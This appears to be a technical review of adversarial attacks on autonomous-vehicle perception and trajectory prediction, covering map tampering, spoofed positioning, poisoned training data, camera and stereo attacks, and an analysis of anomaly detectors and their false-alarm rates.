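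The attacks with full access to the model worked best. The error of Trajectron++ rose from 2.37 m to 4.43 m with the faint changes and to 3.45 m with the switched pixels. These figures measure the error of the closest of ten forecasts, so even the best forecast became much worse. In one example, the model predicted a turn in the wrong direction, and in another, a car that stayed in its lane appeared to change lanes. The tests did not include a planner, so the effect on driving is unknown.

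The changes that did the most damage to image maps are also the easiest to remove. Such a map normally contains only zeros and ones, so a value of 0.03 is an obvious error that rounding would remove. When Zheng and colleagues used a filter that removes small specks, the average error of Trajectron++ on a smaller set of scenes fell from 2.05 to 1.32 m, close to its normal 1.31 m. Smoothing the lists of lane points helped less. For PGP, one of the two models that use these lists, the error fell from 1.35 to 1.12 m, compared with 0.80 m without an attack. The published tests do not include an attacker who designed the changes to survive the filter.

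The experiment also gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage. The search computed a separate altered map for each car at each moment, whereas a map on a server has to be ready before the cars arrive. A fixed map that misleads the predictor about many cars would be much more worrying, because it could affect every vehicle that downloads it. It would also be harder to find, though these results do not show how much harder.

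### A false position for the automated vehicle itself

A laser scanner on a moving vehicle changes position while it scans. At 30 m/s and 20 sweeps a second, it travels 1.5 m during each sweep. Software corrects the resulting distortion using the vehicle's estimates of its own position throughout the sweep. If those estimates are wrong, the correction itself distorts the scan.

*Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2021) simulates this on nuScenes data, using false estimates to represent the effect of counterfeit satellite-navigation signals. In the easiest cases, a detector's average precision for cars (a standard score out of 100) fell from 47 to below 1 when the search could alter both position and orientation, and to about 13 when it could make only smooth changes in position. A car that the detector misses has no history, so the predictor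 makes no forecast for it.

Random errors reduced the score to 6, so most of the damage did not require a search. The detector had trained on scans that were already corrected, so almost any distortion was unfamiliar. Random noise is usually a mild test for trajectory histories, by contrast. A developer could probably gain a lot by training on imperfectly corrected scans, even if attacks were not a concern.

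Li, Wen and colleagues expect other positioning sensors to expose errors of several metres, but worry that errors of a few dozen centimetres could go undetected. A positioning error distorts the scan only if it changes during the sweep, because a constant error moves all the points together. A change of 10 cm in a twentieth of a second corresponds to a false speed of 2 m/s, which should be easy to detect with wheel sensors. Comparing speeds may therefore reveal an error that comparing positions would miss.

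### Training data with a hidden trigger

In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli altered 5% of a predictor's training scenes to plant a hidden fault. The model is meant to predict normally until a nearby car varies its motion slightly in a particular way, the trigger, and then to forecast a false manoeuvre.

The altered scenes have bent lanes, so that the false future appears to follow the road, and they do not openly contain this trigger. A person who inspected one would see a plausible car on a plausible curve. But 5% of Argoverse, one of the study's two datasets, is about 10,000 scenes. Slipping that many into a company's own recordings would be hard, though perhaps less so with data from an outside supplier.

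An attack counted as successful if the trigger made the poisoned model's error more than 1 m larger than a clean model's error on the same input. This comparison is fair because the trigger might mislead a clean model too. Measured by average error, the success rate was 74% to 91%, even though the attacker prepared the scenes with a different model from the one under attack.

How well the poisoning stays hidden depends on the model. For HiVT, the most accurate predictor in the Argoverse tests, the error without the trigger rose from 0.66 to only 0.75 m in the best case for the attacker, while the error with the trigger reached 3.67 m. For another predictor, TNT, one version of the attack raised the error without the trigger from 0.95 to 2.09 m, which any routine test would reveal. A defence that limits unusual training updates reduced the attack's success rate for HiVT only from 91% to 89%.

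An attacker who poisons the training data still has to control another car's apparent motion, either by driving the trigger path or by imitating it through the sensors. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues did not physically test either method. They point out that ordinary traffic could produce such a path by chance, and the model would then make the planted mistake with no attacker present.

### Camera images and stereo depth

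*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi et al.) examines planners that choose a path directly from camera images. These planners score a fixed list of candidate paths, more than 16,000 in one case, and select the one with the highest score, with no separate safety check afterward. If a safe and an unsafe candidate have similar scores, a small change in the image can reverse their order.

The DERAIL attack changes each pixel of the front camera image by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which a person would hardly see. The researchers also simulated a printed patch on a nearby vehicle. The table shows the share of scenes in which the automated vehicle was at fault for a collision.

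| Planner | Unaltered images | Pixel changes | Unaltered, patch test | Simulated patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The pixel changes are a less realistic threat than the patch. An attacker would need access to the camera feed inside the vehicle, and computing the changes takes one to two seconds per image, which is too slow for live driving. The patch doesn't require this access, but it is conspicuous and covers half of the other vehicle's outline in the image. The tests did not include a printed patch, and other road users in the simulation could not react to the automated vehicle.

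GTRS-Dense was the most robust to the pixel changes. It combines several scores, including estimates of collision risk and whether the path stays on the road, but they all come from the same image features, so one corrupted image can distort them together. A check that uses laser or radar data would be more independent. Bouzidi and colleagues also recommend a safety filter between the scoring and the driving.

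A stereo camera estimates distance from the shift of an object between its left and right images. Distance is inversely proportional to this shift, so a small matching error causes a large error in depth. If an object 10 m away shifts by 8 pixels but the camera measures only 4, it estimates the distance as 20 m.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that simple repeating patterns can cause distance errors without any machine-learning search. They attribute the errors to how the cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. With one commercial camera, obstacles appeared up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer than they were.

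In a real-world driving test, half a second of false depth triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The tests at speeds up to 40 km/h were run in the CARLA simulator. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and propose using the similarity between the two images to detect and suppress false depths. A depth error of 12 m is far larger than an in-lane perturbation, and it can cause braking even if no one's path is wrongly predicted.

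### Access, duration and cross-checks

The routes differ greatly in what they require of an attacker, and no single cross-check covers them all. The checks in the last column are based on what each sensor measures, and most have not been tested against these attacks.

| What changes | Access needed | How long it lasts | Evidence | Useful cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser returns near a parked car | The roadside and knowledge of the software | While the objects stay in place | Physical and recorded data | Car's position in camera images |
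| Road markings | The road surface and a similar car for trials | Until someone removes them | Physical, 2018 software | Map, vehicle position, oncoming traffic |
| Map | The map server | Until the map is corrected | Digital | Lane lines seen by the vehicle |
| Automated vehicle's own position | Satellite-navigation signals | While the false signal continues | Simulated | Wheel speed and inertial sensors |
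| Training data | The data supply, plus a trigger on the road | Until retraining on clean data | Digital | A model trained on other data |
| Camera pixels | The live camera feed | One image at a time | Digital | Laser or radar check of the chosen path |
| Stereo depth | The cameras' view | Half a second was enough | Physical and simulated | Laser or radar distance |

A second sensor helps only if it measures the quantity that the attack has changed. Suppose a parked car is 10 m ahead and 3 m to the side, and false laser data make it appear to move sideways into the lane at 1 m/s. Radar measures speed along the line of sight, and that component is only

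$$1\times\frac{3}{\sqrt{10^2+3^2}}\approx0.29\ \text{m/s}.$$

The difference between a parked car and one pulling out is therefore small for radar, but much easier to detect with a camera. After half a second, the false box has moved by more than 2 degrees, or dozens of pixels in an ordinary image, while the car in the image has stayed put. Radar is better for detecting false stereo depth. It would immediately reveal an error of 12 m, while a second camera pointing the same way may add little.

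A neural network that combines sensors may learn to rely on whichever is usually more accurate, even when that sensor is wrong, so combining sensors is not the same as checking one against another. Jing and colleagues suggested a true cross-check, using radar and satellite positioning to detect that a car had entered the oncoming lane, but they did not test it.

Any such check also needs a tolerance, because sensors disagree slightly even in normal driving. If the software accepts differences of up to half a metre, it will catch a box that points backwards but miss a sideways shift of 30 cm, which can change a forecast. A tighter tolerance would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

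If an automated vehicle responds to a sensor-disagreement alarm by braking hard, an attacker can make it brake just by causing two sensors to disagree. A test should therefore record how the vehicle drives after the alarm, as well as whether the alarm went off.

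## What people and simple anomaly checks miss

Checks on a nearby car's motion also need a tolerance, because human drivers weave, brake and turn irregularly. A gross-anomaly check flags only conspicuous departures from normal motion, such as extreme or erratic acceleration. A search algorithm can then look for the most misleading path that passes the check. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people would notice such a path, though researchers often say they would not.

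### The worst path that raises no alarm

Let $A$ be the set of paths that a check accepts. An attack confined to $A$ never raises an alarm. With predictor $f$, recorded history $X$, true future $Y$ and permitted changes $C$, as before, the worst error that goes unflagged is

$$V(A)=\max_{\delta\in C,\;X+\delta\in A} L\bigl(f(X+\delta),\,Y\bigr).$$

The check's false alarm rate is the share of ordinary paths that it flags, $\alpha(A)=\Pr(X\notin A)$. A stricter check accepts fewer paths, so $V(A)$ falls or stays the same, while $\alpha(A)$ rises or stays the same.

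Detector tests instead usually report the share of known attack paths that the check catches. That share measures protection against an attacker who is unaware of the check. A check could catch every path found by an earlier search and still leave $V(A)$ unchanged, because that search wasn't designed to evade the check.

The crude predictor from earlier shows that keeping $V(A)$ low can cause many false alarms. It forecasts a car's sideways position three seconds ahead by adding three times the latest sideways speed to the current position. If the car is at most 0.35 m from its original line and the check accepts sideways speeds up to $u$, the forecast can shift by as much as $0.35+3u$ metres. To keep this shift within half a lane (1.85 m), the check has to flag every sideways speed above 0.5 m/s. But a driver who changes lanes in five seconds averages 0.74 m/s, so the check would flag most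 real lane changes.

Staying within $A$ weakens the attack. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiments on shared sensor data, the false forecast they calculated as a target had a median ADE of about 9 m, but the attack achieved only about 3 m. They describe the constraint that caused this shortfall as a desired consequence of stealth. An error of 3 m can still be dangerous. In one scene, an ADE of 2.78 m brought the predicted path of an oncoming car within 2.32 m of the automated vehicle.

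### Limits on speed, acceleration and lane position

The 2022 search by Zhang and colleagues kept speed, acceleration and jerk within three standard deviations of their means. An automated vehicle that checked for anomalies using the same limits would flag none of the resulting paths.

It would flag some ordinary drivers, however. A path of six positions yields five speeds, eight accelerations and six jerk values, counting the directions along and across the path separately. If each of these 19 values had an independent 0.27% chance of breaking its limit, the chance that at least one did would be

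$$1-0.9973^{19}\approx 5\%.$$

The true rate could be lower, because successive values resemble each other, or higher, because driving data contain more extreme values than a normal distribution.

Such limits also transfer badly between roads. Zhang and colleagues derived an upper speed limit of 20.8 m/s (75 km/h) from NGSIM, the highway dataset they used. A check with that limit would flag every car at normal motorway speed.

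A lane-departure check cannot flag a perturbation that keeps the car in its lane. A stricter check flags any car that strays too far from the middle of its lane. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on highways, includes such a rule in one of its two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver. The models help regulators judge whether a human could have prevented a crash. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models against real drivers.

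In the model with the lane rule, a neighbouring car can drift up to 0.375 m to either side of its lane centre before the modelled driver reacts. Once the car leaves this zone, the driver takes 1.15 seconds to respond and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. With a displacement bound of 0.2 m, a car that starts within 0.17 m of the lane centre never leaves the zone. Large errors still occurred under this bound in the 2022 tests.

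Olleja and colleagues ran the two models on 38 near-crashes, recorded during everyday driving in the US, in which another car had cut in abruptly. The model with the lane rule braked in 34 of them. It braked later than the real driver in 27 and crashed in three. Over all 34, it braked a median of half a second later than the driver.

The other model predicts whether the two cars' paths will meet, so it can react to smaller movements than the first model, whose wider tolerance led to late braking. It avoided every crash and braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, in five of them by more than two seconds. But its narrower tolerance also led to needless braking. It once braked for a car that was still two lanes away, and Olleja and colleagues cite an earlier test on everyday highway traffic in which it often reacted to cars that never crossed the lane line.

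### Erratic acceleration

Paths from the 2022 search change acceleration unusually often, so Zhang and colleagues tried to detect them with a rule that flags a three-second path if the variance of the car's acceleration exceeds a threshold. On the urban Apolloscape data, the rule caught 88% of the altered paths and flagged 27% of the normal ones. Accuracy was similar for all three predictors that the search had targeted.

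Zhang and colleagues also tried a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two labelled groups, using the size and direction of the acceleration. It performed worse than the variance rule. They fitted both detectors to normal paths and randomly perturbed copies of them, without using paths from the search. This avoids tailoring a detector to one attack, but it mainly trains the detector to recognize jitter, and a misleading path can be smooth.

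Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to normal paths that share the adversarial pattern. They call these a small fraction, though the rule flagged more than a quarter of normal paths. Ordinary braking can produce the same variance in acceleration as a deliberate weave. If a driver holds a steady speed for half of the three seconds and then brakes at 3 m/s² for a stop sign, the variance is 2.25 m²/s⁴.

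The alternating path from earlier moves between points a distance $A$ to either side of the line, at two samples a second. Its estimated sideways acceleration is $\pm16A$, so the variance is $256A^2$, which equals 2.25 when $A$ is about 9 cm. So a threshold that catches every such weave of 9 cm or more will also flag the driver who stops at the sign.

Predictors do worse when drivers brake or turn. Zhang and colleagues found that ADE was higher in scenes with an average acceleration above 1 m/s² than in calmer scenes, by 31% without an attack and by 20% with one. False alarms would probably be most common in the high-acceleration scenes, because forecasts are least reliable there.

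Measurement noise also raises the variance. At ten samples a second, the 5 cm position errors considered earlier produce a variance of about 150 m²/s⁴ on their own, more than sixty times that of the stop. Smoothing the positions first would reduce this noise, but it would also remove some of the jitter the rule is meant to detect.

A check on the variance of acceleration can miss harmful paths even if it measures the variance perfectly. Suppose a car starts 0.35 m to the right of its original line and accelerates to the left at a constant 0.224 m/s². After 2.5 seconds it is 0.35 m to the left of the line. Because its acceleration is constant, the variance is zero and no threshold would flag the path. Yet the crude predictor predicts that the car will be 1.86 m to the left of the line three seconds later, which is just over half a lane.

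The driver can then stop the drift by accelerating gently to the right at 0.3 m/s², staying within 0.9 m of the original line. Even in a time window that includes this correction, the variance of the lateral acceleration is at most 0.07 m²/s⁴. A car that started in the centre of a typical lane would not leave it.

Real predictors are more complex, and a search restricted to smooth paths may find smaller errors, but smooth paths have misled them too. In the hidden lane change from 2022, Zhang and colleagues retrained the predictor with random perturbations and smoothed trajectories. They report that this did not help, because the altered path was smooth and natural for most of the attack. Smoothing did help with the false stop, where the perturbed vehicle's speed fluctuated.

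They describe no search that had to keep the variance below the detector's threshold, so the 88% probably overstates what the rule would catch from an attacker who knows the defence and optimises against it. The same argument applies to learned detectors, such as the one in *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories* (2023), although these may accept a smaller set of trajectories as normal.

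### One real alarm in 3,070

Even if attackers never adapted to the variance rule, a single alarm would mean very little. If a share $p$ of all paths is adversarial, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\Pr(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.88\,p}{0.88\,p+0.27\,(1-p)}.$$

If one path in 10,000 is adversarial, the rule flags about 2,700 ordinary paths and an average of 0.88 adversarial ones in every 10,000, so about one in 3,070 flagged paths is adversarial.

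An attack rate of one in 10,000 paths is almost certainly far too high for real traffic. An automated vehicle that checks five nearby cars every three seconds checks 6,000 paths an hour, so at that rate it would meet an attack about every 100 minutes, yet none is on public record. It would also have about 1,620 false alarms an hour, or one every 2.2 seconds.

For half of the alarms to be real at this base rate, the rule would have to catch 88% of the attacks while flagging only about one in 11,400 ordinary paths. A test set with equal numbers of ordinary and altered paths can hide this problem, because 77% of the existing rule's alarms would be real there.

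The vehicle could wait for three alarms in a row about the same car. If successive results were independent, this would flag 2% of ordinary cars and 68% of attacks, and about one alarm in 290 would be real. They are not independent, however, because a driver in stop-and-go traffic may trigger the alarm repeatedly. Three separate three-second windows also take nine seconds, by which time a false cut-in has already had its effect.

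The low share of real alarms also limits how the vehicle can respond. A response is worthwhile only if its benefit in a real attack is more than about 3,070 times the harm it does in a false alarm. Hard braking does too much harm to meet this standard, and it is also what an attacker who fakes a cut-in wants. Ignoring the forecast for a flagged car is risky too, because the car is almost certainly an ordinary one and may really be changing lanes.

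The vehicle could instead leave slightly more space, plan for several possible forecasts, or smooth the flagged path before predicting from it. It could also save recordings for the developer. With more than 1,600 alarms an hour, it could not keep every recording, but it could keep those in which the flagged car's forecast also changed the vehicle's plan. The developer could then look for cars or places that recur across a fleet, though this would not protect the vehicle during the attack.

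### Tighter limits in 2024

*Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024) argues that earlier altered paths differ so much from human driving that anomaly detectors can easily identify them as hazardous. If so, tests with such paths would poorly measure the predictor's robustness. The 88% detection rate from 2022 partly supports this criticism, but the other 12% of altered paths passed the variance rule even though the published search was not designed to avoid it.

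The 2024 method defines its objective in coordinates that follow the lane, and sets its own limits on the path. It handles the limits by Lagrangian relaxation, which in general replaces a hard limit with a penalty:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\bigl(f(X+\delta),\,Y\bigr)-\sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(X+\delta),$$

where $g_i$ measures how far the path exceeds limit $i$ and the weight $\lambda_i\ge 0$ sets the price of doing so. The search can then pass through slightly forbidden paths on its way to a permitted one. The 2022 search, with its shrinking rule, tried only permitted paths.

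The new method succeeded in more than 87% of cases across two predictors and two datasets, a higher rate than any other attack in the comparison. The altered paths also worked on other predictors and despite noise from earlier stages of the driving software. They made the automated vehicle brake hard in a production-grade simulator.

These results fit the acceptance-set argument, since attacks remained effective after the limits became tighter. The abstract gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so the results do not show how well the new paths evade a detector. The 87% is the share of attacks that succeeded, and it does not show whether the variance rule would catch fewer of the new paths than of the old ones.

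### Smooth but wrong outputs

An automated vehicle could also check its own planned path and reject it if it is jerky or undrivable. Results from May 2026 suggest that this check would miss some serious errors. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, three models ran on live data in a test car, without controlling it, at three intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany. Each planned a path from 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and up to ten nearby road users.

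A gradient search changed each of the 97 numbers by at most 0.05. The error at the end of the planned path rose from less than 0.1 m to between 5.2 and 8.0 m. Many of the wrong paths were smooth enough to satisfy basic motion limits but broke rules such as keeping to the lane. Some had excessive curvature, which a motion check might catch.

The remark about smoothness is based on the worst failures, and the experiment did not include an output check, so the share of failures that would pass one is unknown. The search was also far less constrained than a perturbed vehicle would be, because it could alter the automated vehicle's own speed and heading (a heading change of 0.05 radians is about 3 degrees). The result therefore suggests that smoothness is a poor test of whether an output is right, but it does not measure what an in-lane perturbation can do.

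*Beyond Crash* (2026) found something similar for a vehicle that an attack had diverted onto a route the attacker chose. It moved about as smoothly as in normal driving along the same route, but it committed two stop-sign violations, compared with none in the normal runs. A check against traffic rules could have caught those violations, and a check against the map can catch a planned path that leaves the lane. Neither check would necessarily catch needless braking within the lane.

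### What human observers notice

People can easily see a sideways shift of 20 cm. From 20 m away, it covers about 0.57 degrees of the visual field, more than 30 times the finest detail that a person with normal eyesight can make out. It is unclear whether anyone would find the movement unusual, or connect it with an automated vehicle that brakes a moment later.

Published claims of stealth rest mostly on calculations and pictures. Zhang and colleagues call their paths natural because the paths obey the limits on motion, and they treat the displacement bound as a way to adjust stealth. Yin and colleagues present their smoother, speed-dependent paths as better concealed. Cao and colleagues compare plots of the paths and calculate how much the car's behaviour changes. *Beyond Crash* compares smoothness and rule violations and infers that an observer may mistake the diverted vehicle's motion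 for normal driving.

A top-down plot is a particularly weak test. If a figure 10 cm wide shows 60 m of road, a 20 cm shift appears as a third of a millimetre, about the width of a printed line. A still plot also hides most changes in speed, which a driver in the next car might feel the need to react to.

No controlled study appears to have asked drivers or observers to judge adversarially altered vehicle paths. The nearest evidence comes from a study of ordinary traffic, *The PREVENTION Challenge*, in which Quintanar, Izquierdo and colleagues (2020) showed 72 people 30 short highway videos each. A red box marked one car, and participants pressed a key as soon as they thought it was changing lanes. Ten videos showed a change to the left, ten to the right and ten no change.

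Participants recognised real lane changes an average of 1.2 seconds after the change began, and 1.7 seconds before the car was halfway across the line. They made an average of 1.85 errors on the videos with no lane change, compared with 0.6 for each direction of real change. Quintanar and colleagues report that the errors typically occurred when the car moved slightly within its lane, so small in-lane movements can mislead people as well as software.

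The experiment probably made people more sensitive than they would be on the road. The box marked which car to watch, and two thirds of the videos contained a lane change, so they had reason to expect one. They were also young, averaging 24, and a fifth had no driving licence. The driver used an indicator in 83% of the lane changes in the video collection, a cue that a weaving car would not give.

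People faced much the same trade-off between speed and accuracy as an automatic check. Those who waited longer before pressing the key were more accurate, by about 7 percentage points per extra second on the fitted line.

In 63% of the real near-crashes studied by Olleja and colleagues, the driver began to brake while the other car was still entirely in its own lane. The other car's median distance from the lane line was 0.23 m, so a 1.7 m wide car in a 3.7 m lane would have been nearly 0.8 m off centre.

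A 20 cm perturbation is much smaller than that, but drivers notice a movement before they brake, so they must have noticed the car at a smaller offset. Every event in the data was a real and abrupt cut-in, so the data cannot show how often drivers brake for a harmless weave. Both studies suggest that people notice at least some in-lane movement, which is consistent with people taking a perturbed vehicle for one with a slightly careless driver.

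People who review recordings have more time and may do better. In a 2024 study of poisoned training data, Messaoud found that no automatic defence tested, including a check for paths that leave the road, beat manual inspection of random samples. But a reviewer may spot the mismatch in one kind of poisoned example, where a braking vehicle appears with an unrelated curve in the target car's path, while a recorded in-lane perturbation shows only a car that weaves a little and drives on.

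In a fairly simple direct experiment, observers could watch pairs of videos from the driver's seat, one with an altered path and one with an ordinary weave of the same size, and say which was which. If they could only guess, they would be right half the time, and 400 independent answers would measure that rate with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The ordinary weave is essential because without it observers would only have to detect that a car had moved. A second group could drive in a simulator to show how often people notice a perturbed vehicle when nobody has told them to look for one.

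## Detectors that use road context, and how to test them against an informed attacker

A driver who sways left behind a slow truck is probably looking for a chance to overtake. Near a junction, the same sway may be the start of a turn, and on a bend the driver may only be cutting the corner. None of these explanations applies on an empty, straight road. A check based only on the car's own motion applies the same limits in all four cases, so those limits have to be loose enough to allow the largest sway that is normal in any of them.

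A car travelling at 10 m/s around a bend with a radius of 50 m has a sideways acceleration of $10^2/50=2$ m/s². On a straight road, the same acceleration would move it a metre sideways in one second. A detector with a fixed limit must either allow 2 m/s² everywhere or raise an alarm on every such bend. A detector with a map can subtract the acceleration that the bend requires and check only the rest.

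A detector that uses context scores how unlikely a path $X$ is in its surroundings $c$, for example as $-\log p(X\mid c)$. It can flag a sway on an empty road but tolerate the same sway behind a truck. An attacker who knows this can sway where the detector is tolerant. The advantage is limited, because a car swaying behind a truck is more likely to change lanes, so a forecast that it will is less clearly a mistake.

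*An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) combines three detectors for video from the vehicle. One detects unusual scenes, one detects unusual relative motion between two road users, and one uses trajectory prediction to find individual road users who behave abnormally. The ensemble outperformed earlier methods on a large collection of on-road anomalies, but detecting those is a different task from detecting paths that an attacker has optimised to look normal.

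### Separating normal and adversarial scenes

*Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories* (Jiao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes two detectors built for adversarial paths. Both start with a feature extractor, a network that turns a car's last 20 positions, the lane map and the surrounding traffic into 128 numbers. It slides short filters along the positions to pick out patterns of motion, and uses graph neural networks to combine these patterns with information about nearby lanes and cars. Jiao and colleagues trained this network to predict trajectories in normal traffic, then froze its weights.

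The first detector needs labelled examples of attacks. A second network, the encoder, compresses the 128 numbers to 32, and its training pulls normal scenes together while pushing adversarial ones away from them. For two normal scenes with encoded vectors $u_i$ and $u_j$, and $M$ adversarial scenes with vectors $a_m$, the contrastive loss is

$$\ell_{ij}=-\log\frac{\exp(u_i^{\top}u_j/\tau)}{\exp(u_i^{\top}u_j/\tau)+\sum_{m=1}^{M}\exp(u_i^{\top}a_m/\tau)} .$$

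The products measure similarity, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. For example, with $\tau=0.1$ and a similarity of 0.9 between the two normal scenes, the loss is only 0.07 if four adversarial scenes each have a similarity of 0.5 to the first normal scene. If the adversarial scenes also have a similarity of 0.9 to it, the loss is 1.6, and training changes the encoder to separate them from the normal scene.

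The loss never compares adversarial scenes with one another, so they don't have to form a single group, which should help when attacks differ. After training, a support vector machine (SVM) uses the 32 numbers to separate normal scenes from adversarial ones.

### Reconstructing normal driving

The second detector trains only on normal traffic. It compresses the same 128 features into ten numbers, then reconstructs the car's path from them. It treats a badly reconstructed path as anomalous, on the assumption that a network trained on normal driving cannot encode an abnormal path accurately in so few numbers.

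Three of the ten numbers represent the driver's sideways intention (straight on, left or right). A fourth represents aggressiveness, using time headway, the time between two successive vehicles passing the same point. The other six can describe anything else about the path. Jiao and colleagues train the first four numbers to match the intention and headway in the recorded traffic. They also train small networks called discriminators to push each part of the description towards a chosen statistical distribution, which for headway is log-normal.

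The reconstruction training gives little weight to small errors. For an error $e$ below 1 m, each coordinate adds $0.5e^2$ to the loss, so an error of 0.2 m adds 0.02 while one of 1 m adds 0.5. A steady drift within the lane can also be described with only a few numbers. An attacker might therefore find harmful paths that this detector reconstructs quite well, though the published experiments did not include such a search.

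### Detection scores on Argoverse

Jiao and colleagues tested the detectors on two datasets of urban driving, Argoverse 1 and 2, with two kinds of attack. One maximised the forecast error in any direction, and the other pushed the forecast sideways. (The paper calls the first kind "random", although it too comes from a search.)

Their main measure is ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of attacks that a detector catches against the share of normal scenes that it flags, across all alarm thresholds. If $S$ is the anomaly score, the area equals the probability that a random adversarial scene scores higher than a random normal one:

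$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Pr(S_{\text{adversarial}}>S_{\text{normal}}),$$

where a tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Detector | Attack labels? | Argoverse 1, any direction | Argoverse 1, sideways | Argoverse 2, any direction | Argoverse 2, sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on acceleration | Yes | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Intention and headway features with SVM | Yes | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
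| Contrastive | Yes | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| One-class SVM on the path | No | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Reconstruction | No | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The contrastive detector is clearly the best, but the table does not show how much of its advantage comes from context. Unlike the SVM on acceleration, it uses a map and the surrounding traffic, but it also has a much more powerful network. Jiao and colleagues also tried an SVM directly on the 128 features, but one of its published scores is probably a misprint. Its ROC AUC is 0.61, about the same as for acceleration alone, while its area under the precision-recall curve is 0.68, close to that of detectors with a ROC AUC around 0.85. Retraining the full detector without the map and the other cars would be a cleaner test of how much context helps.

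### From scores to false alarms

A ROC AUC of 0.93 is hard to translate into alarms on the road. Jiao and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are real, with recall $R$, the share of attacks that the detector catches. They set recall at 0.8, so the precision follows:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\quad\Rightarrow\quad P=\frac{F_1R}{2R-F_1}.$$

At this recall, F1 cannot exceed 0.89, so the 0.99 listed for the contrastive detector against sideways attacks on Argoverse 2 must be an error.

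Calculating a false alarm rate from precision requires knowing what share of the test scenes were adversarial. Random guessing gives a precision equal to that share. The weakest detectors did little better than guessing, with a precision of 25 to 28%, so about a quarter of the scenes were probably adversarial. The estimates below use that share and the earlier example of an automated vehicle that checks 6,000 paths an hour.

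| Detector, any-direction attack | Precision | Normal scenes flagged | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on acceleration | 37% | 45% | 2,700 |
| Contrastive | 82% | 6% | 350 |
| Contrastive, trained only on sideways attacks | 62% | 16% | 970 |
| Reconstruction | 55% | 22% | 1,300 |

The contrastive detector's false alarm rate is much lower than the 2022 variance rule's 27%, although that rule caught slightly more attacks and worked on different data. The contrastive detector would still raise a false alarm about every ten seconds, and real attacks are so rare that nearly all of its alarms would be false.

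In the third row, Jiao and colleagues trained the detector on sideways attacks and tested it on any-direction ones. ROC AUC fell only from 0.93 to 0.89, but the estimated number of false alarms nearly tripled. Among the versions that compressed the features, ROC AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.58 without intention and headway, but only from 0.85 to 0.81 with them. Information about what the driver is doing therefore seems to help with unfamiliar attacks. Detectors trained on any-direction attacks still found sideways ones relatively easily.

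This was a mild test of unfamiliar attacks. Both kinds came from the same search method, and only the objective changed.

### What the contrastive detector may have learned

A detector can score well by recognising a side effect of the test attacks. Jiao and colleagues used the gradient search introduced by Zhang and colleagues, which alters positions to mislead the predictor without using any information about the detector. In a later version of the paper, they add that no position could move by more than 1 m.

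Argoverse records ten positions a second. At that sampling rate, the search produced jagged paths that no car could drive in the left-turn tests, and it may have done the same here. The contrastive detector could then have learned to recognise jagged motion. A drivable attack would not have this jaggedness and might evade detection.

This is an inference, and there is evidence against it. The project page describes hard physical limits on the altered paths, at least for the lower-rate Apolloscape data. If the Argoverse paths had been very jagged, the SVM on acceleration should have done better than 0.59 to 0.75. However, it may have missed the jitter because normal paths contain tracking noise, or because a simple boundary on a series of accelerations cannot detect irregular changes of sign.

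A detector could also be tested on drivable attacks that cause the same forecast errors as the original attacks, and on normal paths with added jitter that barely changes the forecast. If it misses the drivable attacks and flags the jittered normal paths, it has mostly learned to find jitter.

The published scores also leave out some attacks that may be dangerous. Jiao and colleagues included an adversarial path only if it caused a sideways forecast error above 1.5 m or, for the any-direction attack, an ADE above 5 m. This sensibly excludes paths that do not mislead the predictor, but it also excludes attacks with smaller errors that could still matter. In the false lane change from 2022, an average sideways error of 1.27 m was enough for the planning logic to require impossibly hard braking. Attacks of that size may also be harder to detect.

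### Watching the forecast errors instead

A detector can also check whether recent forecasts came true, regardless of how the path looks. If an attack repeatedly makes the automated vehicle predict a cut-in that never happens, the forecast errors rise no matter how smoothly the perturbed vehicle drives.

Whether a forecast error counts as high depends on the traffic. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that forecast errors fall into a low and a high group. The high group made up 6% of the errors for GRIP++ on highway data and 42% for FQA on urban Apolloscape data. In their example of a drive from a busy city centre to the airport, no single threshold would suit both the streets and the highway. Their detector estimates which group the current error belongs to and adjusts its threshold.

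Their later method, in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026), also considers how errors follow one another. It compares each block of successive errors with the normal pattern and calculates a difference $D_k$. It then adds up whatever exceeds an allowance $\zeta$:

$$W_k=\max(0,\;W_{k-1}+D_k-\zeta),$$

and raises an alarm when $W_k$ exceeds a threshold $b$. With $\zeta=0.2$ and $b=1$, a steady difference of 0.5 adds 0.3 per block and triggers the alarm at the fourth block. One bad block alone does not.

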